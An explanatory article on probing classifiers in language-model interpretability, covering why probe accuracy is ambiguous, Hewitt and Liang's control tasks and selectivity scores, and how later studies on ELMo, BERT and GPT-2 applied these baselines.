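# Control tasks, selectivity and other baselines for probing classifiers

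## What a probe measures and why its accuracy is ambiguous

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal activations of another neural network to find out what those activations contain. If a probe can tell nouns from verbs using only a language model's activations, the model presumably represents the difference in them. The method spread through language research from about 2015 and is still widely used. *LPASS* (2025), a paper on finding security flaws in code, lists recent applications ranging from studying hallucinations to reducing sycophancy.

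A probe's accuracy is ambiguous because the probe is itself trained on thousands of labelled examples. Its score may come mostly from what it learned from those labels, with little contribution from the network under study. Researchers have built baselines to separate these cases, including control tasks, which give each word a fixed random label in place of its real one.

### The procedure

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the method formally. An experimenter freezes a trained model f, feeds it inputs x, and records the activation vector f_l(x) at some layer l as the representation. Each representation is paired with a label z for the property of interest, usually from an annotated corpus. The experimenter then trains a second model g, the probe, to predict z from f_l(x), and scores it on held-out examples. The score depends on the probe and the probing data as well as on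 the probed model and its training data, although papers tend to report it as a fact about the model.

The standard example is part-of-speech tagging, labelling each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. The traditional list has eight categories, while the Penn Treebank, a widely used annotated corpus of English, has 45. A word type is a distinct word, and a word token is one occurrence of it, so "the dog saw the cat" has five tokens and four types. Each token gets its own tag, so "love" is tagged as a noun in "love is blind" and as a verb in "they love cheese".

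Most probes are either linear or multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs). A linear probe computes softmax(Wh + b), where h is the representation, W and b are learned weights, and the softmax turns one score per label into probabilities. It can only separate labels with flat boundaries. An MLP probe adds one or more hidden layers between the representation and the softmax. With one hidden layer, it computes softmax(W₂ g(W₁h)), where g is a simple nonlinear function, typically one that sets negative numbers to zero. With enough hidden units, it can approximate practically any function of its input.

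The minimum comparison for a probe's accuracy is either chance (one divided by the number of labels) or the majority-class baseline (the accuracy of always guessing the most common label). In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) trained probes to sort sentences into eight bins by length. Chance was 12.5%, and always guessing the largest bin gave 20.1%. Beating these baselines shows only that the probe used something in its input that correlates with the label.

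### Early probes and the conclusions people drew

Belinkov traces the approach to two 2015 papers, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, who trained classifiers on static word embeddings (one vector per word type, regardless of context). Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, applied the idea to image recognition and compared probes to thermometers placed throughout a network. They fitted a linear probe after each block of layers in ResNet-50, a deep network for recognising objects in photographs. The probe's error fell from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last, and rarely rose from one block to the next.

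Adi and colleagues trained probes on sentence vectors, using examples from 150,000 Wikipedia sentences, to predict a sentence's length, whether it contained a given word, and which of two words came first. They reasoned that if no classifier can learn to predict a property from a vector, the property is not encoded in the vector, "or rather, not encoded in a useful way". In *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) extended this approach to ten tasks with 100,000 training sentences each. They added the positive inference that if a classifier can predict the tense of the main verb, the encoder is "storing readable tense information" in its vectors.

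A probe's accuracy, whether high or low, can reflect the probe rather than the representation. Conneau and colleagues tested several encoders, including an auto-encoder, a network trained to compress a sentence into a vector and reproduce the sentence from it. Such a vector has to carry a good deal of information about the words. Yet a probe that had to identify which of 1,000 words a sentence contained scored 17.5% on these vectors, compared with 91.6% on a plain average of word embeddings. Conneau and colleagues suspected that the auto-encoder stored the words in a form too complicated for their probe.

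### If the input survives, any function of it is learnable

Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a representation keeps all the information in its input, a flexible enough probe can learn any task from it, given enough labelled examples.

If different inputs always give different representations, each representation h determines its input x, and therefore any property z = t(x) of that input. So a function from representations to correct labels exists, a wide enough MLP can approximate it, and training will find it given enough data. This holds for any t. The property could be part of speech, whether the word's third letter is a vowel, or the result of a coin tossed once for every sentence. A probe trained on the raw text would also succeed by this argument, so a probe's success alone doesn't show that the representations reflect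 learned grammar.

Current language models apparently meet this condition. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that decoder-only language models, the family that includes GPT-2 and Llama, almost surely give different prompts different final-token representations. The weight settings under which two prompts collide form a set of measure zero, and neither random initialisation nor gradient descent lands in it. The proof treats activations as real numbers, but computers round them, so the paper's experiments also matter. About five billion comparisons between the representations of 100,000 prompts found no collisions, and none appeared in models with coarsely rounded weights. The theorem does not cover older architectures such as BERT. For these, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing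 for Linguistic Structure*, assumed uniqueness, plausibly reasoning that two sentences are extremely unlikely to produce exactly the same vector.

However, information that is present in a representation can still be hard to extract. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, reconstructed ten-token prompts from GPT-2's last-layer activations. They got 66.9% of prompts exactly right in their baseline setting and 97.5% with a larger search, at 27.5 seconds per token. Their method also runs guesses through GPT-2 itself, which ordinary probes do not do. Real probes have a few hundred hidden units and a finite training corpus, so they fall short of the limit that Hewitt and Liang describe, but their accuracy does not show by how much.

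### Tagging from word identity alone

A probe hardly needs the sentence to tag parts of speech. Suppose the vectors encode only word identity, so each word type has a 1 in its own position and 0 everywhere else. Every pair of words is then equally similar, and the vectors contain nothing about grammar. A linear probe trained on them has a separate column of weights for each word type. Training pushes that column towards the tag the word most often carried in the training data, so the probe becomes a lookup table.

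A lookup table that gives each word its most common tag can score well even when the vectors have no grammatical content. Suppose a test set has 1,000 tokens, of which 600 belong to types that always take one tag. The table gets all of these right. Another 360 belong to ambiguous types whose most common tag is correct 85% of the time, so it gets 306 of these right. The last 40 are words that never appeared in training. The table labels them all "noun" and is right for 20. In total it tags 926 tokens correctly, or 92.6%.

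Those numbers are invented but close to the real ones. Lecture slides from the University of Washington report 90.3% accuracy for giving each word its most common tag, or 93.7% with a good treatment of unknown words. Slides from Texas A&M University give about 90% for the same method and about 97% for proper taggers. They add that only about 11% of word types in the Brown corpus, an older collection of English texts, are ambiguous, though these tend to be very common words, such as "that". So a probe with 95% accuracy is far above a chance level of 2% but may be only a few points better than looking up each word's most common tag.

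### Three readings of a high score

A probe can score well because the representation organizes tokens by the property being probed. For part of speech, tokens with the same tag cluster together, and a simple boundary separates them from the rest, even for words absent from the probe's training data. People usually mean this when they say that a model encodes part of speech.

The probe may instead compute the answer from other information. Adi and colleagues trained probes to predict which of two words came first in a sentence, given vectors for the two words and the average of the sentence's word vectors. The average is the same whatever the word order, yet the probes scored 70%, where chance was 50%. When the researchers removed the sentence vector and trained again, accuracy fell by only about three points. The probe had learned from its training examples where English words usually appear.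 The tense task of Conneau and colleagues has a similar problem. Averaged word vectors don't mark which verb is the main one, but they still reached 89.1% because in 95.2% of test sentences the main verb has the same tense as most of the other verbs.

The remaining possibility is memorisation, which is all the lookup table above does. Testing on held-out sentences stops a probe from succeeding by memorising whole sentences, but it can still memorise word types, because new sentences consist mostly of words seen in training. Some researchers knew this early on. Adi and colleagues noticed that when they drew the negative examples for their word-content task at random, classifiers tended to memorise which words were usually positive and which negative, so they drew the negatives from words that also served as positives. Conneau and colleagues made sure that no target word in their tense and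 number tasks appeared in both training and test data.

One score can reflect all of these, and the line between what the representation lays out and what the probe computes is not always clear. Probes on averaged word vectors also predicted sentence length, with 45% to 65% accuracy against the 20.1% baseline. Adi and colleagues traced this mainly to the length of the averaged vector, which shrinks as more words go into the average. The average does contain information about sentence length, but only because of how averages behave, and the probe has to do some arithmetic to extract it.

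### Simple probes against complex ones

Before 2019, researchers disagreed about how much computation a probe should be allowed to do. Alain and Bengio chose linear probes because an image classifier's last layer is itself linear. The network therefore needs its classes to be linearly separable by that layer, and a linear probe measures how separable they are. In 2018, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema warned that a more complex probe might infer features that the network never uses, although this is a separate problem that affects simple probes too.

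Conneau and colleagues wanted large training sets so that they could train multi-layer probes, in case an encoder stored a property nonlinearly. On their translation-trained encoder, moving from a linear probe to an MLP raised accuracy on tense only from 87.8% to 89.5%, but on the depth of the sentence's parse tree from 45.7% to 51.7%. They observed that the larger gains came on tasks that arguably need the most nuanced linguistic knowledge. The encoder may store these properties nonlinearly, or the probe's hidden layer may compute part of the answer, and we cannot distinguish these explanations from the accuracies alone.

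Simple and complex probes mostly ranked models in the same order, which reassured some researchers. This agreement helps with comparisons between models but doesn't clarify what any single score means. Linear probes can also memorise, since the lookup table was a linear probe. Alain and Bengio recognised that some layers of their image networks had millions of features, enough for a probe to fit random labels, which they said would make its measurements "entirely meaningless". They reduced the number of features partly for that reason.

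### From accuracy to bits

Accuracy counts right answers and ignores how confident the probe was. Information theory gives a finer measure, and several later baselines use it. The entropy of a label T is the average uncertainty about it before seeing anything:

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

Two equally likely tags have an entropy H(T) of 1 bit, and sixteen have 4 bits. The conditional entropy H(T | R) is the average uncertainty about the tag that remains once the representation R is known. Mutual information, I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R), is how much knowing R reduces uncertainty about the tag on average, in bits.

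Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, because it requires the true probabilities. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, call the mutual information "intractable" for this reason. A probe assigns its own probability q to each label. Its cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ q(correct label) on test data, and training normally minimises the same quantity. With unlimited test data, cross-entropy is never lower than H(T | R), and the two are equal only if the probe's probabilities are the true ones. So H(T) minus the cross-entropy is a lower bound on the mutual information.

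Take 100 tokens, half nouns and half verbs, so that H(T) is 1 bit. Suppose the representation sorts them into two groups of 50, one with 45 nouns and 5 verbs, the other the reverse. Then H(T | R) is 0.47 bits and the mutual information is 0.53. Three probes all guess the majority tag of each group and all score 90%:

| Probability the probe gives its guess | Accuracy | Cross-entropy (bits) | Estimated information (bits) |
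|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 90% | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.68 | 0.32 |

The probe with the true probabilities measures all the available information, while the underconfident and overconfident probes underestimate it. On real English text with 16 tags, Pimentel and colleagues estimated the tag entropy H(T) at 3.61 bits. A probe given only word identity reduced this uncertainty to 0.64 bits, removing about four fifths of it without using context.

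The amount of information in a representation does not by itself explain a probe's accuracy. By the data processing inequality, processing a representation R cannot add information about a property T, so I(T; c(R)) ≤ I(T; R) for any function c. Each layer of ResNet-50 computes its output from the one before, so the last block cannot hold more information about the object in the photograph than the first. Yet the linear probe's error fell from 94% at the first block to 31% at the last, because the object's identity had become easier to extract. Ease of extraction means how simple a probe, or how little data, is enough to read the property off. Alain and Bengio illustrated this by comparing a photograph of a lion with the raw bytes of the image file. The bytes hold at least as much information, but a person on the savannah could recognise the lion in time only from the photograph. In 2020 Pimentel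 and colleagues could name only one possible attempt to define ease of extraction formally.

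## Control tasks: a fixed random label for each word type

A lookup table can tag most words correctly, so a probe's accuracy means little until we know how much of it could come from memorisation. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang proposed training the same kind of probe on a control task, which keeps the sentences, the representations and the set of possible labels but replaces the real labels with random ones that stay fixed for each word type. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising which label goes with each word.

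### Building the task

For each word type v in the corpus vocabulary V, the experimenter draws one random behaviour C(v), independently of every other type. Each token x_i then gets the label C(x_i), regardless of the rest of the sentence. In part-of-speech tagging, the behaviour is one of the 45 tags. If "love" draws the tag for plural nouns, it is labelled a plural noun in both "love is blind" and "they love cheese". The experimenter trains a probe on these labels and scores it on held-out sentences, as with the real tags.

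Hewitt and Liang drew the tags in proportion to their frequency among real tokens, so that common tags would stay common, though they note that the exact distribution isn't crucial. The frequencies match only on average, because a single draw for a word like "the" determines the label of a large share of the tokens. For example, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, gave each distinct word a random tag, and the most common label covered 6.6% of tokens in their control task, compared with 12.6% in the real one.

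A control task needs both structure and randomness. A token's label must depend only on its word type, and each type's label must be drawn independently at random.

If we labelled each word type with its most common real tag instead of a random label, and the network had learned to group nouns together, a probe could use that grouping to score well without memorising much. Random labels prevent this because, as Hewitt's blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes* explains, no representation can have learned them in advance. Knowing one word's label also doesn't help predict another's, so the label of "dog" is no help with "dogs" or "cat".

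Without the structure, every token would get its own random label. Nothing a probe learned from the training sentences would then apply to the test sentences, and every probe would score at chance.

### Adapting it to syntax trees

Hewitt and Liang built a second control task for dependency edge prediction. A dependency tree links each word in a sentence to its parent, the word it depends on. In "the dogs love the birds", the parent of "dogs" is "love" and the parent of the first "the" is "dogs". The probe has to output the position of each word's parent, which is a number from 1 to T in a sentence of T words.

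That makes it impossible to assign each word type a fixed position, since "attach to word 7" has no meaning in a five-word sentence. Hewitt and Liang used three behaviours that work at any length, and drew one of them for each type with equal probability:

- attach to itself (y_i = i)
- attach to the first word (y_i = 1)
- attach to the last word (y_i = T)

Suppose the random assignment gives "first" to "the" and "birds", "itself" to "dogs" and "last" to "love". The correct outputs for the example sentence are then 1, 2, 5, 1, 1. These links don't form a tree, but the real task also scores each link separately, so the two tasks still share an output space.

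This version requires slightly more than memorising words. The probes score each candidate parent from two vectors, the candidate's and the word's own, and are not given the candidate's position. To attach "the" to the first word, a probe must therefore recognise the first word from its vector. The control score thus depends partly on how easily a probe can identify the first and last words of a sentence from their representations.

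### The accuracy ceiling

Even a probe with perfect memory cannot score 100% on a control task, because some test words never appeared in training. Let s be the share of test tokens whose type occurred in the training data. A perfect memoriser gets all of these right. For the remaining tokens it can only guess, since nothing in the training data or the representations bears on the label. If a guess is right with probability c, the ceiling is

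s + (1 − s) × c

For example, a corpus with three possible tags might have the training sentences "the dogs love the cat" and "the cat saw love". Their nine tokens comprise four nouns, three determiners (words like "the") and two verbs. We draw a label for each word type with probabilities in the ratio 4 : 3 : 2, including the types that appear only in the test sentences, "the dogs love the birds" and "the birds fear the cat".

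| Word type | Real tag | Control label | Training tokens | Test tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | determiner | verb | 3 | 4 |
| cat | noun | determiner | 2 | 1 |
| love | verb or noun | noun | 2 | 1 |
| dogs | noun | noun | 1 | 1 |
| saw | verb | noun | 1 | 0 |
| birds | noun | verb | 0 | 2 |
| fear | verb | noun | 0 | 1 |

The control labels are verb, noun, noun, verb, verb for the first test sentence and verb, verb, noun, verb, determiner for the second. The random draw happened to give "dogs" its real tag.

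Seven of the ten test tokens belong to types from the training data, so s is 0.7. The other three are two tokens of "birds" and one of "fear". The best guess for an unseen word is "noun", which is right with probability 4/9. The ceiling, averaged over possible draws, is therefore 0.7 + 0.3 × 4/9, or about 83%. With the labels in the table, a perfect memoriser that guesses "noun" gets "fear" right and "birds" wrong twice, for a score of 80%.

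In a realistic corpus the ceiling is much higher. If 4% of test tokens are unseen and the most common tag covers 12.6% of tokens, the ceiling is 0.96 + 0.04 × 0.126, or 96.5%. It is even higher for the dependency version, because a guess among three behaviours is right at least a third of the time.

A probe trained on real tags can often label an unseen word correctly, but a probe trained on the control task can only guess. Unseen words therefore widen the gap between the two scores, even for a probe that has memorised every word in its training data.

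When training and test data share no types, the ceiling falls to chance. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, encountered this with linear probes on Pythia, a family of open language models. Some of their probes predicted numerical statistics, such as a word's probability given the previous word. For these, they split the data so that no word, pair or triple (depending on the statistic) appeared in both training and test sets. They scored the probes by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average.

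The control probes had a negative R² throughout, because labels memorised for other word types predict the labels of new types worse than a plain average does. Selectivity is the real score minus the control score, so the real probes' selectivity was higher than their R². The excess does not measure how well the probes could memorise.

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) left control tasks out of *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* because their training and test sets shared no words. They trained linear probes to predict how often a given letter occurs in a word. Memorising whole words would not have helped a probe at test time, so a control task would have added little.

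Their further claim that the split makes memorisation structurally impossible is too strong. Language models break many words into fragments, and for such words the probe read the vector of the last fragment. Separating the words keeps a probe from reusing whole words it has memorised, but two different words can end in the same fragment. If "ness" occurs at the end of words in both sets, a probe could memorise that words ending in it contain at least two s's.

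### What the task measures

To succeed on a control task, a probe has to identify the word from its vector and output that word's arbitrary label. This is easy when the vector has one position per word type, as in the lookup table, but real representations are dense vectors with far fewer dimensions than there are words. A linear probe with 45 labels and d-dimensional vectors has about 45 × d weights regardless of vocabulary size, and those weights have to fit thousands of unrelated label assignments. Adding a hidden layer gives the probe more capacity to fit these assignments.

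*Designing and Interpreting Probes* uses a toy language to show why this ability matters. The language has three parts of speech, Q, R and S, but the network's representations distinguish only two groups of words, with R and S in the same group. A probe given only the groups cannot separate R from S, and its errors correctly show that the network doesn't separate them either. If the representations also identify each token's word, the probe can memorise which words are R and which are S. Its accuracy then rises, which hides the fact that the network groups R and S together.

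Control accuracy measures how well a probe can do by memorising a label for each word type, but not whether it does so on the real task. A probe that can memorise thousands of arbitrary labels might still tag real words using some general property of their vectors, particularly if that is easier to learn. A high control score therefore makes a high score on the real task ambiguous, but it does not show that the representations lack the property.

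The control score also depends on the representations, although Hewitt and Liang describe control tasks as learnable only "by the probe itself". Li and colleagues tested this by training the same probes on GPT-2 and on a copy of it with random weights. With random weights, the control score fell from 69.6% to 45.7% for an MLP probe and from 48.8% to 35.8% for a linear probe. The labels were equally arbitrary in both cases, so the scores probably fell because word identity was harder for these probes to extract from the random network's vectors. A low control score can therefore mean that the probe is weak or that the representations make word identity hard to extract.

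This doesn't undermine Hewitt and Liang's basic point, since they were interested in how the probe and representation together produce an accuracy. But it does mean that control accuracy depends on the network as well as the probe design, so it has to be measured again for each network. A lookup table on the raw text would solve the control task without any network. This fact is the basis of a different objection, which led to another kind of baseline, the control function.

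### Why fully random labels don't work

Random labels were already familiar in machine learning when Hewitt and Liang adopted them. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues gave every training image its own random label and trained standard image networks on the relabeled images. The networks fitted the labels almost perfectly. On ImageNet, with over a million training images and 1,000 classes, the Inception network reached 95.2% accuracy on the training set and 0.1% on the test set, about what chance would give.

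Their aim was to find out how much a network can memorise, a question with a formal counterpart in learning theory. The empirical Rademacher complexity of a set of functions H, on inputs x₁ to x_n, is

R̂_n(H) = E_σ [ sup_{h∈H} (1/n) Σ σ_i h(x_i) ]

Here each σ_i is +1 or −1, chosen by a coin toss, and the supremum measures how well the best function in H fits the tosses. When functions output values between −1 and +1, a result of 1 means that H can fit any labelling of those inputs. The definition involves only the inputs being fitted, not new ones. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes from this that the networks generalise well even though the set of functions they can learn isn't simple.

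For judging probes, however, these labels are nearly useless. Zhang and colleagues trained several networks on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with these results when they used no explicit regularisation (techniques meant to limit overfitting):

| Network | Test accuracy, real labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 85.8% | 100.0% | 9.8% |
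| AlexNet | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| MLP, three hidden layers | 52.4% | 100.0% | 10.5% |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

The networks perform very differently on real labels, but with random labels each fits nearly the whole training set and scores about 10% on the test set. The smallest, with a single hidden layer of 512 units, is built much like a typical MLP probe. A test score on fully random labels would not distinguish such a probe from a far weaker one. Control tasks avoid this problem because each word type keeps its label in new sentences, so memorising labels during training raises a probe's test score.

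Descriptions of the method sometimes omit this distinction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines a control task as one that "assigns random labels to inputs" and doesn't mention that the label must stay fixed for each word type. A reader who took this literally might shuffle the tags over individual tokens. With the most common tag at 12.6%, any probe would then score at most about 13% on the control. A probe with 97% accuracy on the real task would score 84 points higher there than on the control, even if it had only memorised words.

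### Choosing what recurs

A control task can also assign fixed random labels to units larger than a word. Wang and colleagues assigned them to pairs and triples of words when their probes predicted statistics of pairs and triples. The experimenter has to identify a unit that a probe could memorise in training and that recurs in the test data. There may be no suitable unit when the labels apply to whole sentences, since sentences rarely repeat.

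*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses position in place of word type. Its probes take a hidden state from a model's written reasoning and predict whether inserting it into another run will recover the correct answer. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising a state's position. One control therefore gives all states at the same position the same random label. Another keeps each position's real success rate but randomises which questions succeed, so a probe can do no better than learn the rate for each position. All 50 probes at the layers the paper focuses on beat this second control, so they picked up differences between states at the same position.

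## Selectivity scores and what they showed about probes and layers

Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the matching control task. If a probe gets 97% of the real tags right and 93% of the random labels right, its selectivity is 4 percentage points. In Belinkov's notation, the two accuracies differ only in the probe's labelled data. The experimenter trains a separate probe for each task, so selectivity describes a probe design on a given representation rather than a single trained probe.

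Hewitt and Liang looked for probes with high accuracy and high selectivity. They reasoned that if a probe is bad at memorising arbitrary labels, its accuracy on the real task is more likely to come from the representation.

### Equal accuracy, unequal selectivity

Their experiments used ELMo, a 2018 language model that reads text in both directions through two recurrent layers. The outputs of the first and second layers are called ELMo1 and ELMo2. They started with ELMo1 because earlier work had found it the most useful layer for many tasks, including tagging and syntax. They trained probes on 39,832 sentences from the Penn Treebank and scored the probes on its development set. By default, each hidden layer of an MLP probe had 1,000 units.

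The simplest probe for dependency edges was bilinear, meaning it combined the two words' vectors through a single weight matrix, with no hidden layer.

| Task | Probe | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
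| Dependency edges | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency edges | MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependency edges | MLP, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

(The paper's text gives the default bilinear probe a selectivity of 16.7, but that figure belongs to a version trained with dropout.)

On part-of-speech tagging, the linear probe and the MLPs are almost equally accurate, so accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer one. But an MLP can also learn arbitrary labels for nearly every word, which the linear probe can't do. Hewitt and Liang concluded that the MLP's extra 0.1 points of accuracy may come from its greater capacity and not from anything in ELMo. The linear probe still memorised many of the arbitrary labels, since its 71.2% accuracy on them is far above what guessing among 45 labels would give.

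On dependency edges, the one-hidden-layer MLP learned the control task's arbitrary attachments slightly better than the real ones. The control task is easier because it has only three possible behaviours, and a probe can solve it by recognising the word and the ends of the sentence. Finding a word's real parent depends on the whole sentence. The result therefore doesn't mean that ELMo1 lacks syntax.

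Hewitt and Liang also compared the mistakes of ten linear probes and ten one-hidden-layer MLPs on part of speech. The largest single source of the MLPs' advantage was that they were better at the subtle distinction between adjectives and nouns in phrases like "rental equipment". However, they often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, where the treebank has a singular. Hewitt and Liang suspected, but did not test, that the MLPs had picked up markers of plurality and signs of a proper noun separately and then combined them. If so, the MLPs were making this distinction themselves, and their output reflected ELMo less faithfully.

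### Making a probe worse at memorising

Hewitt and Liang then tried to restrict the probes so that they would memorise less without losing accuracy on the real task. Researchers already used some of these restrictions, mainly to prevent overfitting.

| Restriction | Part of speech | Dependency edges |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller hidden layers, or weight matrices of lower rank | Higher selectivity at almost no cost | Higher selectivity at a small cost |
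| Training on 10% or 1% of the sentences | Higher selectivity | Large loss of accuracy |
| Weight decay (a penalty on large weights) | Higher selectivity at some settings | Higher selectivity at some settings, especially useful here |
| Dropout (randomly switching off units during training) | No consistent gain for MLPs | Large gain for the bilinear probe, little for MLPs |
| Early stopping | Little effect | Higher selectivity for MLPs |

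Shrinking the hidden layer worked best for part of speech. With 10 hidden units instead of 1,000, the one-hidden-layer MLP scored 97.2% on the real tags, only 0.1 points lower, while its control accuracy fell from 92.8% to 80.6%. This raised its selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6. A linear probe with a rank-10 weight matrix reached a selectivity of 33.0, with 97.0% accuracy. Both probes reduce each representation to ten numbers before predicting a label. Ten numbers are apparently enough to distinguish real parts of speech, but too few to recover the unrelated labels assigned to thousands of words.

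Dependency edge prediction involved more of a trade-off between selectivity and accuracy. Weight decay raised the one-hidden-layer MLP's selectivity from −0.7 to 6.2 but lowered its accuracy from 92.3% to 90.5%. A two-hidden-layer MLP with 50 units per layer reached 92.8% accuracy, but its selectivity was only 3.0. The most accurate bilinear probe reached 91.0%. Hewitt and Liang inferred that ELMo holds some information about syntax trees that a bilinear probe cannot extract, so an MLP may sometimes be the right choice. However, these scores don't rule out the alternative that the MLP computes part of the answer itself.

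Cutting the training data raised selectivity for part of speech because a probe can apply a general rule about nouns to many words, but must see a word at least once to learn its arbitrary label. Part of the gain is automatic, because a probe trained on 400 sentences never sees many of the test words. This lowers the highest accuracy it could reach on the control task, even if it memorised its training data perfectly.

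The dropout result challenged existing practice the most, since dropout was the most popular way to keep probes simple. Dropping 40% of units lowered the one-hidden-layer MLP's selectivity on part of speech from 4.5 to 4.1, because accuracy rose more on the control task than on the real one. This makes sense because a memorised word label is also useful in new sentences, so methods that close the gap between training and test scores don't necessarily discourage this kind of memorising.

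The bilinear probe was an exception. Dropout raised its selectivity from 6.6 to 16.7, with 90.4% accuracy. The setting Hewitt and Liang picked by hand had a selectivity of only 7.9, although they wrote that their chosen settings beat dropout in every case.

Later work on larger models also mostly found linear probes more selective than MLPs. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained probes on 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B, to predict a word's inflection (such as plural or past tense) and its lexeme, the dictionary word behind it ("walk" for "walked"). Their MLPs had only 64 hidden units. Halfway through BERT-Base, the linear probe scored 97.7% on inflection with a selectivity of 55.6, and the MLP scored 98.3% with a selectivity of 41.6. In some cases the MLP was more selective. A quarter of the way through Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, its selectivity on English inflection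 was 58.8, compared with 48.3 for the linear probe.

### Reopening the comparison of ELMo's layers

Several studies had found that probes tag parts of speech more accurately from ELMo1 than from ELMo2, which suggested that the first layer represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison with control tasks and added a baseline representation called Proj0. They made Proj0 by running ELMo's trained word vectors, which don't depend on context, through a recurrent network with random weights, which mixes in context without any training.

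The control accuracies below come from subtracting the published selectivities from the real accuracies.

| Representation | Linear: real | Linear: control | Linear: selectivity | MLP: real | MLP: control | MLP: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proj0 | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
| ELMo1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

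With a linear probe, ELMo1 scores 0.6 points higher than ELMo2 in accuracy but 5.4 points lower in selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggested that word identity explains both differences. Knowing a word helps greatly in tagging its part of speech, and ELMo1's vectors may make the word easier to identify because ELMo1 is closer to the input. A probe on ELMo1 could then score higher in accuracy by relying on word identity, even if ELMo2 represents parts of speech just as well or better.

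Hewitt and Liang used the same argument for Proj0, a network with random recurrent weights. With a linear probe, part-of-speech accuracy is 96.6% on ELMo2 and 96.3% on Proj0. With an MLP, ELMo2 does slightly worse than Proj0. But control accuracy is higher on Proj0, by about ten points with the linear probe and seven with the MLP. Since probes on ELMo2 have less access to word identity and still do about as well, Hewitt and Liang argued that these probes must be using something ELMo learned about parts of speech.

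The numbers support the first half of this explanation. Control accuracy falls steadily from Proj0 to ELMo1 to ELMo2, so arbitrary word labels do become harder to read off. Li and Subramani's results for BERT-Base follow a similar pattern, and their lexeme task gives a separate measure of how accessible the word is:

| Depth in BERT-Base | Inflection: real | Inflection: control | Inflection: selectivity | Lexeme: real |
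|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.4 | 58.6 | 34.8 | 85.8 |
| 50% | 97.7 | 42.1 | 55.6 | 66.5 |
| 100% | 95.1 | 34.2 | 60.9 | 50.7 |

From the middle of the network to the top, the probe's accuracy on inflection falls by 2.6 points, but its selectivity rises by 5.3 points because control accuracy falls by 7.9. Over the same layers, the lexeme becomes much harder to recover.

The second half of the explanation, that probes on ELMo1 score higher *because* they use word identity, remains untested. Control accuracy doesn't measure what a probe relied on when tagging real words. ELMo1 might make both word identity and part of speech easier to extract, and then the original conclusion would be right. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, Hewitt wrote that the result does not confirm the hypothesis but "merely reopens the question". Settling the question would require holding word identity fixed,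 as later researchers did by conditioning on word embeddings. Others ranked the same layers by description length, which takes the probe's complexity into account.

On dependency edges, only the MLP probe was more selective on ELMo2 than on ELMo1 (1.4 versus −1.0). The bilinear probe's selectivity was 6.2 on ELMo2 and 6.7 on ELMo1, although Hewitt and Liang reported that ELMo2 was more selective "across all probes" on both tasks. The bilinear probe's accuracy differed much more clearly between layers, at 89.7% on ELMo1, 84.5% on ELMo2 and 79.9% on Proj0. For syntax, then, selectivity gives little reason to doubt the original ranking of the layers.

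### Does control accuracy belong to the probe?

Hewitt and Liang's table shows that the same probe design can have very different control accuracies on different representations. Li and colleagues encountered this problem when they used selectivity to evaluate a new probing method.

Their method uses GPT-2 itself to tag words, without a separate classifier. They give GPT-2 the sentence followed by the word they want to tag, then read its prediction for the next token, restricted to a set of new symbols that stand for the tags. They freeze GPT-2's weights and train only a prefix of vectors for 200 artificial tokens, placed before the text to steer the model towards the task. They hoped this would leave less room for a probe to learn the task on its own.

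One study compared prompting with an MLP probe and a linear probe in two ways. It measured their selectivity, and it also reset all of GPT-2's weights to random values and trained each probe again on the real tags. The reasoning behind the second test was that a good probe should fail when the network has learned nothing. Always guessing the most common tag gives 12.6% accuracy.

| Probe | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity | Real accuracy, random GPT-2 |
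|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 |
| MLP | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 |
| Linear | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 |

Prompting ranks as the worst of the three probes by selectivity, where it scores lowest. It ranks as the best when the probes are tested on the random network, because it does barely better than guessing there.

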